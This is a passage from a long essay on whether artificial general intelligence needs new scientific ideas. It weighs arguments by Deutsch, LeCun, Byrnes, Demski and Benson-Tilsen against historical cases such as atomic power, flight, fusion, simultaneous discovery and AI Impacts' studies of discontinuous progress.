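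Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book he was criticising and had cited only an essay from 2001. His main answer to the complexity brake was that the brain's design is simpler than the finished brain. The human genome holds roughly 50 million bytes after compression, and he attributed about half of that to the brain, so most of the brain's detail must come from repeated patterns and from learning. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

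The genome argument limits how long the program can be, but not how hard it is to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes, and almost all of them are useless. The planning example has a similar weakness. Programmers knew exactly what counted as a correct plan and only had to find one faster, whereas Allen and Greaves were writing about a case in which nobody knows what the program should do.

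As AI Impacts lays out the argument, Allen and Greaves also had to rule out routes other than understanding cognition, since engineers might copy a brain without understanding it or create something equivalent from scratch. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) defends copying, arguing that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered this, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. This is a good objection to relying on scans alone, but the extra knowledge needed to copy a brain is how neurons behave, which is a different problem from how thought works. Cannon's reply therefore weakens the claim that AGI needs a theory of cognition,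 though the neuroscience he would need is also missing.

Language models belong to the other route, creation from scratch. Building an AGI without being able to explain how it thinks would prove Allen and Greaves wrong. Language models are not that proof, but they are evidence against the first premise, because developers have made this much progress without a theory of cognition.

### Building without a theory

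The most common reply to Allen and Greaves is that evolution produced human intelligence without a theory. This refutes the strict claim that a theory is necessary, but it doesn't show that people can do without one on a timescale they care about, because evolution had advantages that AI researchers lack.

Benson-Tilsen says in his dialogue with Demski that natural selection acted on whole lives. It could favour a small genetic change that affected how a mind developed over 20 years, just as it could favour one that affected a half-second reaction. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs. Benson-Tilsen grants that quick feedback is also a huge advantage, and he expects people to be able to make AGI about a million times faster than evolution produced general intelligence. But he also expects lopsided systems along the way, strong wherever success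 is quick to measure and weak elsewhere. Demski agrees with the whole comparison.

Engineers have also built things before they understood them. Steam engines were in use before the theory of thermodynamics, but their builders could tell whether a change had made the machine better. Demski thinks AI researchers are in the same position, since they can try an idea and see whether it works. Another participant had compared fixing the flaws of language models one by one to whack-a-mole, and argued that some unforeseen flaw would always remain. Demski answered that this would be fatal in safety work, where a single missed flaw might be catastrophic, but that developers trying to make AI more capable can miss flaws and try again as often as they like.

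Unlimited attempts help only if researchers can recognise a better result. Benson-Tilsen doubts that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can measure creative thought, because they tend to consist of short, similar tasks with clear answers. So this reply works well for any ability that developers can measure easily, but for slow, original thinking it depends on whether somebody finds a usable measure.

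Optimists also cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs with human knowledge built in were eventually beaten by general methods of search and learning that used more computation. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write in by hand, and that researchers should instead build methods that can discover them.

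This is strong evidence that developers don't need to work out how people recognise faces or choose chess moves and then program it in. But somebody still has to find the general method. Benson-Tilsen accepts the lesson and thinks the missing ideas are themselves general, concerning how learning and feedback fit together. He takes it as a reason not to hand-build the visual filters of an image recogniser, but thinks it leaves open how much researchers still have to discover about learning. Sutton himself doesn't think language models are enough. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they lack goals and don't learn from experience as animals do.

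### Deutsch and the creation of explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks AGI depends on progress in philosophy. His essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, begins by arguing that AGI must be possible. According to the laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object to any desired precision. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do everything a brain does. Yet Deutsch thought that in 2012 nobody was any better at writing such a program than Alan Turing would have been in 1950.

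Deutsch argues that the field lacks an account of how people create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing and then eliminating their errors through criticism, not by deriving theories from repeated observations. For example, Deutsch had seen thousands of dates in which the year began with 19, but he was not surprised when years started to begin with 20, because he had an explanation of how calendars work.

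He also argues that ordinary programming cannot fill the gap. A programmer normally specifies what a correct output looks like. Nobody can do that for a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, because anyone who could specify the acceptable explanations would already have discovered them. Improving programs by trial and selection has a similar problem if judging them requires the ability the programmer is trying to create. *Creative Blocks* predates large language models, but *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies its argument to them. On this view, language models recombine their training text, and no amount of scaling will make them originate a theory.

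Readers of the forum LessWrong raised several objections in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One pointed out that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and check them against existing data without knowing the answer in advance. Another replied that testing every possible hypothesis would take far too long. When the first reader said that creativity was just search, guided by experience of similar problems, the reply was that this was true in the way that dark matter is "just physics". The exchange turns what Deutsch considers impossible into a problem of efficiency. Computers lack a quick way to find promising ideas, and researchers can test whether training can teach a model to do that.

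Readers also criticised the calendar example. A learner that had seen only the years 1990 to 1999 might well expect the next to begin with 19, but one that had seen other sequences of numbers would expect 2000. One reader cited Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data. It considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so simpler rules count for more. A short rule for counting can then outweigh "always 19". No computer can carry out the full calculation, and a reader sympathetic to Deutsch noted that every statistical method fails once its assumptions about the world no longer hold. Even so, the example shows only that crude generalisation fails, and does not rule out better methods of learning from data.

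A machine that produced a good new explanation of something nobody had understood would be the obvious refutation of Deutsch, but he has since made his claim harder to refute. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed for a future "GPT-8". Deutsch said that nobody can test for AGI as they would test a piece of software, because what distinguishes people is a history of choosing what matters to them. According to the summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, progress in AI is also not progress in AGI. If only a machine with its own motives would count against the theory, it gives little help in judging how close AI has come to AGI as defined here, by what a system can do.

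### World models and learning on the job

LeCun's and Byrnes's objections concern language models directly, so they are easier to check. LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. A system with a good one could plan by comparing the likely results of different actions. He doubts that more text would supply it, because nobody writes down much of what children learn about the physical world by looking and touching. Training a network to predict every detail of a video would not work well either, since most details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed networks that predict an abstract summary of what comes next, without those details.

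LeCun has also argued that errors build up when a model writes one piece of text after another. If each piece has an independent chance *e* of sending the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces has about a 37% chance of staying correct, and that chance falls towards zero as the answer gets longer.

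The formula is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. A reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back, so an error need not be final. People also make mistakes at every stage of a long job, and often succeed because they learn from them. A better test is whether a model's chance of success keeps rising when it has more time, as a person's often does.

Someone can agree with LeCun that AI systems lack adequate world models and still expect present methods to produce them. One commenter on Demski and Benson-Tilsen's dialogue agreed that world models were the bottleneck for acting in the real world, but thought neural networks might provide them and a search through possible actions might supply the rest of what is needed. LeCun would be wrong that a different approach is necessary if a language model, improved by ordinary training, could plan reliably in unfamiliar physical situations.

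Byrnes thinks the gap is in how models learn, specifically their inability to improve on the job, which Toner also listed. After training, a language model can use new information only by holding it in its context window, the text it can process at one time. More training gives the model more knowledge to start with but doesn't remove this limit. Byrnes points out that humans invented language, science and industry over thousands of years without anyone giving them training data. He attributes this to the brain's learning algorithm, which he expects researchers to discover.

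Demski accepts that a model can learn only a limited amount after training, but he expects longer context windows and better reasoning to make up much of the difference. Benson-Tilsen thinks that even a model trained continuously would not form new concepts as quickly as people do, or rework old ones to fit new situations. An experiment could help settle this by giving a language model months in an unfamiliar field, with no new human examples, to see whether it keeps improving and starts to produce its own ideas. If it did, Byrnes would lose his main reason for expecting a different algorithm. The brain is proof that such an algorithm exists, but not that AGI requires it.

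### Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen does not claim to know what the missing ideas are. His argument is about where the burden of proof lies, and he sets it out in steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer does not contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel does not happen to be a bridge. General intelligence is therefore probably a long way off.
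3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas.
4. People should therefore be fairly uncertain when AGI will come, which means spreading their probability over a long period.

Demski accepts the first step, though he expects the ideas to be easier to find. He also accepts the comparison with steel but rejects the conclusion drawn from it, because the same reasoning would have implied that the first bridge was a long way off even while people were hard at work building it. Benson-Tilsen replied that the presence of builders does make a bridge much more likely, but that predicting they will finish within a few years requires knowing what the job involves and how much of it remains.

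They disagree most about the third step. Demski points out that he can talk to his computer as he would to a person, which once would have seemed strong evidence of general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen calls his answer the "missing update". When a language model does something impressive, he argues, people rightly conclude that it is more capable than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. Demski agrees with something like this, and says he had expected such fluent conversation to come with more real understanding.

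The warning about the missing update is fair, but a sceptic who always applies it can dismiss every new success. Demski worries about this because people can keep redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot yet do.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that more text will help because people rarely write down how they think. A mathematician publishes the finished proof and leaves out the false starts, half-formed ideas and small judgements that led to it. Benson-Tilsen names George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov as rare exceptions who wrote about the process. A model trained on the results is therefore exposed to intellectual leaps but doesn't learn how to make them.

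Demski doesn't think a model has to copy that hidden process, because training on checkable problems rewards whatever reasoning works. He expects a model that gets better at proving theorems to eventually start inventing useful abstractions, because harder proofs will require them. He also cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write the function's code, although that code had never appeared in their training. Benson-Tilsen thinks this shows a model attaching a name to concepts it already had, whereas a child forms the concept of a chair before learning the word. The experiment is evidence that models can infer rules nobody stated, but it doesn't show them creating the kind of concept Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

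The two also disagree about what past improvement shows. Demski compares progress to water rising behind a dam, slowly at first and then by several feet, and thinks it reasonable to worry that it will soon overflow. Benson-Tilsen answers that much of the recent rise came from a second dam upstream, which is now fully open. He means that developers gained a great deal by training on text that humans had already written, which they can only do once. Demski doubts that this source of progress has run out. He also thinks it could lead to the next one, if models that have absorbed the research literature help people combine its ideas.

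In 2025, Benson-Tilsen predicted that in the next few years language models probably would not come up by themselves with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science by themselves, or match the models of that time with 300 times less training data. He later thought the last figure should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000. He had in mind a model trained on about ten times as many books as a well-read person has finished by age 40.

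These predictions rule out some outcomes, which makes his position more useful than a general appeal to creativity. Testing the first two still requires someone to judge what is interesting or insightful, while testing the third requires only a count of the training data. Benson-Tilsen would give much less weight to success at practical work. A commenter who doubted short timelines said he would change his mind if models could do realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. Benson-Tilsen replied that acting competently was not a strong sign of approaching AGI, and that he would not be very surprised if self-driving cars soon worked or AI took over some jobs like managing vending machines.

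By the end of the dialogue, Demski had lowered his estimate that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would happen before 2030 from 50% to about 30%. He had counted two changes of direction in the research so far, and at that pace researchers might find only one or two more before AI began to speed up the search. He put the chance of superintelligence by mid-2030 at no more than 10% if the only change were larger training runs, even with 568 times as much computation. His forecast therefore depends on ordinary researchers finding new ideas in time, while Benson-Tilsen compares the ideas they need to insights that most scientists never have in their careers.

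### Why a missing idea need not take long

Someone can believe that AGI needs new science and still expect it soon. Deutsch thinks a single idea might be enough, although it would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had. He argues that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information behind this ability must lie in the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

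A LessWrong reader found a gap in this inference. Suppose intelligence needs four components, and chimpanzees have three of them. The fourth explains the difference between the species, but an engineer starting from nothing would need all four. Another reader recalled a rival explanation, that humans think much as other animals do and got further mainly because they became better at passing on what they learn. Deutsch's argument therefore suggests that evolution's last step was short, but it does not show how many steps remain for AI researchers.

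Byrnes expects little delay after the discovery for different reasons. He thinks the people who find the brain's learning algorithm will already have powerful computers, large datasets and an industry eager to use the result, and that a brain-like system would need far less computation than today's largest models.

The first systems with lasting memory might still work badly, as new technologies usually do. They could be expensive and unreliable, and engineers could need years to improve them. Progress could then look slow for a time and change suddenly, because better performance saves only part of the labour as long as people have to check everything an AI does. Once the system is reliable enough to work unchecked, most of the remaining labour disappears at once.

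AI might also shorten the search for the idea itself. Demski thinks researchers have long had more ideas than they could test. He describes a professor whose design for a thinking machine would take several generations of graduate students 30 years to program, and asks what would happen if AI did the programming in a few weeks. Researchers could then try many neglected proposals and learn from the failures. Benson-Tilsen agrees this would help but doubts it would more than double the speed of the research that matters, because deep ideas come from long struggle and extra time does not produce proportionally more of them.

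Even if uncertain people should spread their probability widely, as Benson-Tilsen argues in the last step, that does not settle how long the wait will be. Two people could both say they have no idea when the discovery will come and still make very different forecasts. One who gives every year of the next century the same chance of bringing AGI puts 10% on the first ten years, while one who thinks a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100 years puts 50% on the same period.

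## What the history of discovery shows

People on both sides look to the history of other fields to judge how long unpredictable discoveries take. Those who think AGI could come soon cite atomic power and the aeroplane, which arrived within a few years of experts dismissing them. Sceptics cite controlled fusion, which scientists have been expecting for decades. The original accounts often differ from the versions people quote.

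### Atomic power

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and, while crossing a London street, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientific American's retelling, *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history*, puts Szilard in the audience, but Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled reading about the speech in the newspapers.

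Rutherford's point was narrower than the famous phrase suggests. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the report in The Times, in which he was discussing atoms split with a beam of protons. A single collision might release more energy than the proton had carried, but on average the experimenter would lose energy. He was right about that method. He also seems to have doubted atomic power more broadly, since Szilard's editors quote a 1939 biography in which Rutherford says that people are unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

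The historian John Jenkin, whose work the blog summarises, thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. If he is right, the remark is poor evidence of what experts can foresee.

Szilard had an idea for a nuclear chain reaction but knew of no element that could sustain one. A neutron carries no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If an element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, those two would release four, then eight, and a large enough lump would keep the reaction going. Szilard suspected beryllium because he thought its mass meant it might break apart, but he was relying on a published mass for helium that was wrong. He wanted to pay somebody to test all 92 elements, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the £2,000 this required. Experiments on indium were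 also unsuccessful.

On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent because he could not make the process work. Before the letter arrived, he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium. The first working chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

Only nine years passed between the "moonshine" remark and a reactor, so an expert's dismissal doesn't prove that the wait will be long. But Szilard, who had the best idea, had given up before chemists working on a different question made the missing discovery. That fits the new-science view well, except that the wait was short. Lack of money may have lengthened it. Szilard's 1934 patent application had named uranium and thorium as elements that might break up and release energy, so the survey he wanted might have found the answer years earlier. It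 might also have missed the answer, as Enrico Fermi's group in Rome did when they bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and didn't realise they had split it.

### Powered flight

In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901, two years before he and his brother Orville flew, he had told Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces the speech.

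Wilbur Wright told the story as a joke at his own expense seven years later, and he had never thought flight impossible. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* includes a May 1900 letter in which he told the engineer Octave Chanute that he had believed in human flight for some years. He grew pessimistic in 1901 after the brothers' new glider produced far less lift that summer than the published tables predicted. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and replaced the tables with their own. Wrong published numbers had misled Wilbur, as they later misled Szilard, and neither man could have known how soon somebody would correct them.

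Outsiders were more doubtful. Orville Wright later said that people generally regarded flight as impossible, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*. In France, belief in a flying machine was at its lowest just before Chanute brought news of the Wrights' gliders, according to Dayton History Books. Yet a small group of enthusiasts had been making progress for years. *The Wright Brothers* describes how the brothers studied the writings of the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, and how the American scientist Samuel Langley's work gave them confidence that the problem could be solved.

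The aeroplane came from careful measurement and a series of improvements to earlier designs, made by people who were sure it could be done. This is closer to steady progress than to new science, and the public was surprised mostly because it didn't know what the enthusiasts were doing.

### Steam engines and fusion

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712. In the early 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled the fuel efficiency of such engines by testing one change after another, and James Watt's separate condenser roughly doubled it again. Sadi Carnot published his theory of the greatest efficiency an engine could reach only in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson formulated the first and second laws of thermodynamics only around 1850.

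This supports Demski's case for trial and error, but Newcomen had earlier science to build on. In his engine, steam condensed under a piston and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Natural philosophers had shown that air has weight and learned to make vacuums in the 1640s and 1650s. An inventor in 1600 lacked that knowledge and might never have gained it by tinkering with the machines of the day. Optimists think AI researchers already have the science they need, as Newcomen did, while pessimists think they still lack it, like the inventor in 1600. The history of steam can't settle which group is right.

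Controlled fusion is the opposite case, because the theory came first. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how light nuclei combine in stars, and American scientists set off a fusion bomb in 1952. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled way. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Powering the lasers took about 300 megajoules, and no power station yet runs on fusion.

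People often cite the history of fusion power to mock confident dates for AGI. Fusion power has stayed out of reach for 70 years while thousands of capable people have worked on it. The obstacle has mostly been keeping the fuel hot and dense enough for long enough, so fusion is a poor example of waiting for new science. Researchers raised the product of temperature, density and time about ten-thousandfold in the three decades to the late 1990s, but it still fell short of what a power station needs. This should worry optimists about AGI more than pessimists, because rapid progress can continue for decades and still fall short of the goal.

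Low funding also partly explains the delay in fusion power. An American government plan from 1976 gave dates for a working fusion reactor at several levels of funding. Spending later fell below the lowest level, at which the planners expected no reactor at all. AI companies are not short of money in this way, so this cause of delay does not apply to them.

### What surprised experts can tell us

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the nuclear and aviation cases to argue that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people who go on to build them. He writes that a fire alarm is useful less as evidence of fire than as permission to leave the building without looking foolish. He expects no such signal for AGI,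 because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why breakthroughs are hard to foresee. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is 50 years off or two. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed group knows, but everyone else judges by what they know themselves. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by their present tools. Yudkowsky guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field of neural networks could do five years earlier, and some informal answers on Twitter supported this.

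Yudkowsky also describes a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future was not based on any real model of future progress.

Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he built a reactor that did so. In Szilard's version, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said 10%. Yudkowsky's account leaves out that Fermi had thought of the possibility independently, had already raised it at a meeting in Washington and soon set up an experiment to test it. Fermi was hardly blind to the possibility, and his later success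 doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

A reader of the essay made a related point using the example of someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the last, the correct expectation is 20 more rolls, so being surprised when the one comes up is not a sign of bad forecasting.

How much weight to give an expert's claim that a breakthrough is "decades away" depends on the share of experts who say this when the breakthrough is near (*a*) and the share who say it when the breakthrough is distant (*b*). Hearing the claim should multiply the odds that the breakthrough is near by *a*/*b*. If both shares are 90%, the claim should not change the odds. If *a* is 30% and *b* is 90%, it should cut them to a third of what they were.

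The examples of Rutherford and Wilbur Wright show that *a* is above zero. We cannot measure *b*, or even *a*, from such examples, however many there are, because nobody has collected the breakthroughs that experts saw coming. Yudkowsky thinks the two shares are about equal, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when the wait was in fact 50 years. If he is right, expert pessimism is no reason to expect either a long wait or a short one. He expects that after the next breakthrough, people will still not know how many more AGI requires.

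Which remarks become famous also depends on what happens later. Twelve years before Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, a Professor Richardson told the same association that atomic energy would provide a limitless supply of power if people could intensify and control it, according to *Atomic Energy* (1921), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion. If atomic power had proved impossible, writers might now quote Richardson as an example of scientific hype and Rutherford as an example of good sense.

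### Simultaneous discovery

Collections of cases avoid some of this problem. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people, often within a few years of each other. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If discoveries depended mainly on rare genius, so many coincidences would be very unlikely. Ogburn and Thomas argued that earlier work brings a discovery within reach, and several people may then find it. For example, nobody could invent the steamboat until there were steam engines, and then many people tried.

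The chain reaction is another example. Within about three months of hearing that Hahn had split uranium, three groups had found that the process releases neutrons. Frédéric Joliot led one in Paris, and Szilard and Fermi worked in separate groups at Columbia University. The two Columbia groups were not fully independent, because Fermi's experiment worked poorly until he borrowed Szilard's neutron source.

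The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries that were made independently by more than one person, and he argued that this was the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by several if other researchers had not abandoned their work after reading that someone had beaten them to it. Even great scientists were often replaceable in this sense. Merton found that Lord Kelvin had acknowledged at least 32 occasions on which others had independently made his discoveries.

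This is encouraging for optimists, because if an idea is within reach and thousands of researchers are looking for it, its discovery does not depend on a second Einstein. But the argument applies only once the preconditions are in place, so even an inevitable discovery can be a century away. Pessimists doubt that AI has reached that point. Some contributors to a discovery also seem irreplaceable to those involved. Wilbur Wright wrote after Chanute's death that the whole history of progress in flying would have been different without Chanute.

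A more basic objection is that failed searches and discoveries nobody made leave no entry in such lists. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a way to think about the gap in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. The chance that exactly *k* hands land on a particular apple is about e^(−1)/*k*!, which gives these numbers:

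- 368 apples that nobody touches;
- 368 that one man touches;
- 184 that two men touch;
- 61 that three men touch.

Merton and Barber had found 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three, close to the last two figures. If the model is right, researchers at any time miss more than a third of the discoveries within their reach. The match cannot confirm this, because nobody can count missed discoveries. The model also leaves out discoveries beyond anyone's reach, and pessimists would count the missing ideas for AGI among these.

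Researchers eventually find some of the ideas their field has neglected. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until three botanists independently rediscovered them in 1900. The three rediscoveries look like strong evidence for simultaneous discovery, but the case also shows that a field can overlook a finished idea for 34 years.

### How often progress jumps

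AI Impacts examined a different question, which is how often a technology suddenly improves far faster than before. Its researchers looked at 37 trends, or 38 in the final tables, ranging from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. They measured each jump, or discontinuity, by the number of years of ordinary progress it was worth. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is:

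jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the old record

The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, jumped in 1987. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any known material did this had risen by an average of 0.41 degrees a year. A new ceramic then raised the record from 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986 to 93 kelvin in 1987. That 58-degree gain equalled about 141 years of progress at the old rate, so after one year the record was about 140 years ahead of the old trend.

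AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that met both conditions. The sizes below come from the project's main page (AI Impacts, 2015), which the researchers later updated.

| Event | Record it broke | Jump in years | Apparent cause |
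|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 100 | Unclear, but five record-breaking pyramids followed one another within about a century |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Fastest short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 | The ambition of one engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
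| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Fastest short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | A lasting cable replaced one that had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Fastest Atlantic crossing | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
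| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Fastest delivery of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor came soon after a surprise in basic science. The transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Somebody tracking the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

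The results also depend on the choice of measure and curve. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that accelerates more sharply and fits the earlier data better.

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. This figure is a poor guide to technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They gathered about 90 suggestions, partly by asking on social media, offering a reward and searching online for graphs with abrupt rises, and kept those for which they could find data. Grace treats 32% as at best an upper limit. Averaged over all years of data, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any one year, and large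 jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress.

Nuño Sempere, who had investigated ship sizes for the project, tried to estimate how common jumps are from a less selected sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had included a jump. He decided that 19 had one, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies. He guessed that about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter criteria, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

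Technologies that had a big jump took an average of 88 years to reach it, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. From this, Sempere estimated a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that has such a jump at some point. For AI, he raised the chance of ever having a large, robust jump to about 30% and the yearly chance to about 2%, but admitted he had no principled method for doing so.

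Sempere's sample is less skewed towards jumps, but his judgements are more subjective. Of the eight technologies that AI Impacts had also studied, he had marked seven as plausible big jumps and AI Impacts had confirmed only three, so cutting his count was reasonable. A list of famous technologies also leaves out those that never worked, which matters to anyone using it to estimate whether a hoped-for invention will arrive.

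### Revolutions without jumps

Both studies counted jumps in performance and found that large ones were uncommon. Optimists might take this as a sign that AGI will arrive through steady progress, but pessimists are waiting for a new idea, which the studies did not count. The historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) helps to distinguish new ideas from jumps in performance. Kuhn thought scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a paradigm they all accept. As results that do not fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it. In a revolution, they adopt a new paradigm, with new ideas about which problems matter and what counts as solving them.

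The steady-progress view resembles a prediction that normal science will be enough, which the new-science view rejects. Yet one of Kuhn's main examples of a scientific revolution had little immediate effect on performance. When Nicolaus Copernicus placed the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits in 1543, his system predicted their positions about as well as the old one. The predictions improved greatly more than 60 years later, when Johannes Kepler replaced the circles in Copernicus's system with ellipses.

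Several of AI Impacts' cases follow this pattern. The first ceramic superconductor, found in 1986, was the surprising one, because physicists had not expected such a material to work and their theory seemed to set a limit of about 30 kelvin. It worked at 35 kelvin, a jump equal to only 26 years of progress at the earlier rate. A related material produced the 140-year jump the next year, and afterwards the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. The printing press caused no clear jump in the number of books produced, but the time this number took to double fell from 104 years to 43.

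The Wrights' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships' crossing speeds. In AI, the image-recognition network AlexNet, which led many researchers to take up deep learning in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Large jumps can also happen without a revolution in thinking, as they did with the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun. Smooth progress is therefore weak evidence that a field's basic ideas have not changed, and performance need not stall and then jump when a field needs a new idea.

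Byrnes's view is an exception because he expects one simple discovery to lead to AGI quickly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a similar argument, that if intelligence depends on a single simple insight, finding it would cause a jump in progress. It replies that people have discovered many simple things and jumps are still rare. It called the frequency of jumps "extremely low" when the researchers had verified about five. By 2020 Grace had concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common, which weakens the reply somewhat.

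The pace of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even for people who had been right to think that the old methods were running out.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on who is watching. One reader of Sempere's analysis asked whether the growth of large ships looked continuous to people in Japan under the shoguns. Researchers may not recognise a revolution even in their own field, since Kuhn argued that textbooks hide revolutions by presenting earlier work as steps towards the present view. A future historian could disagree with Toner and call the transformer a revolution while accepting the same measurements of what it did.

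## Whether discoveries are getting harder to make

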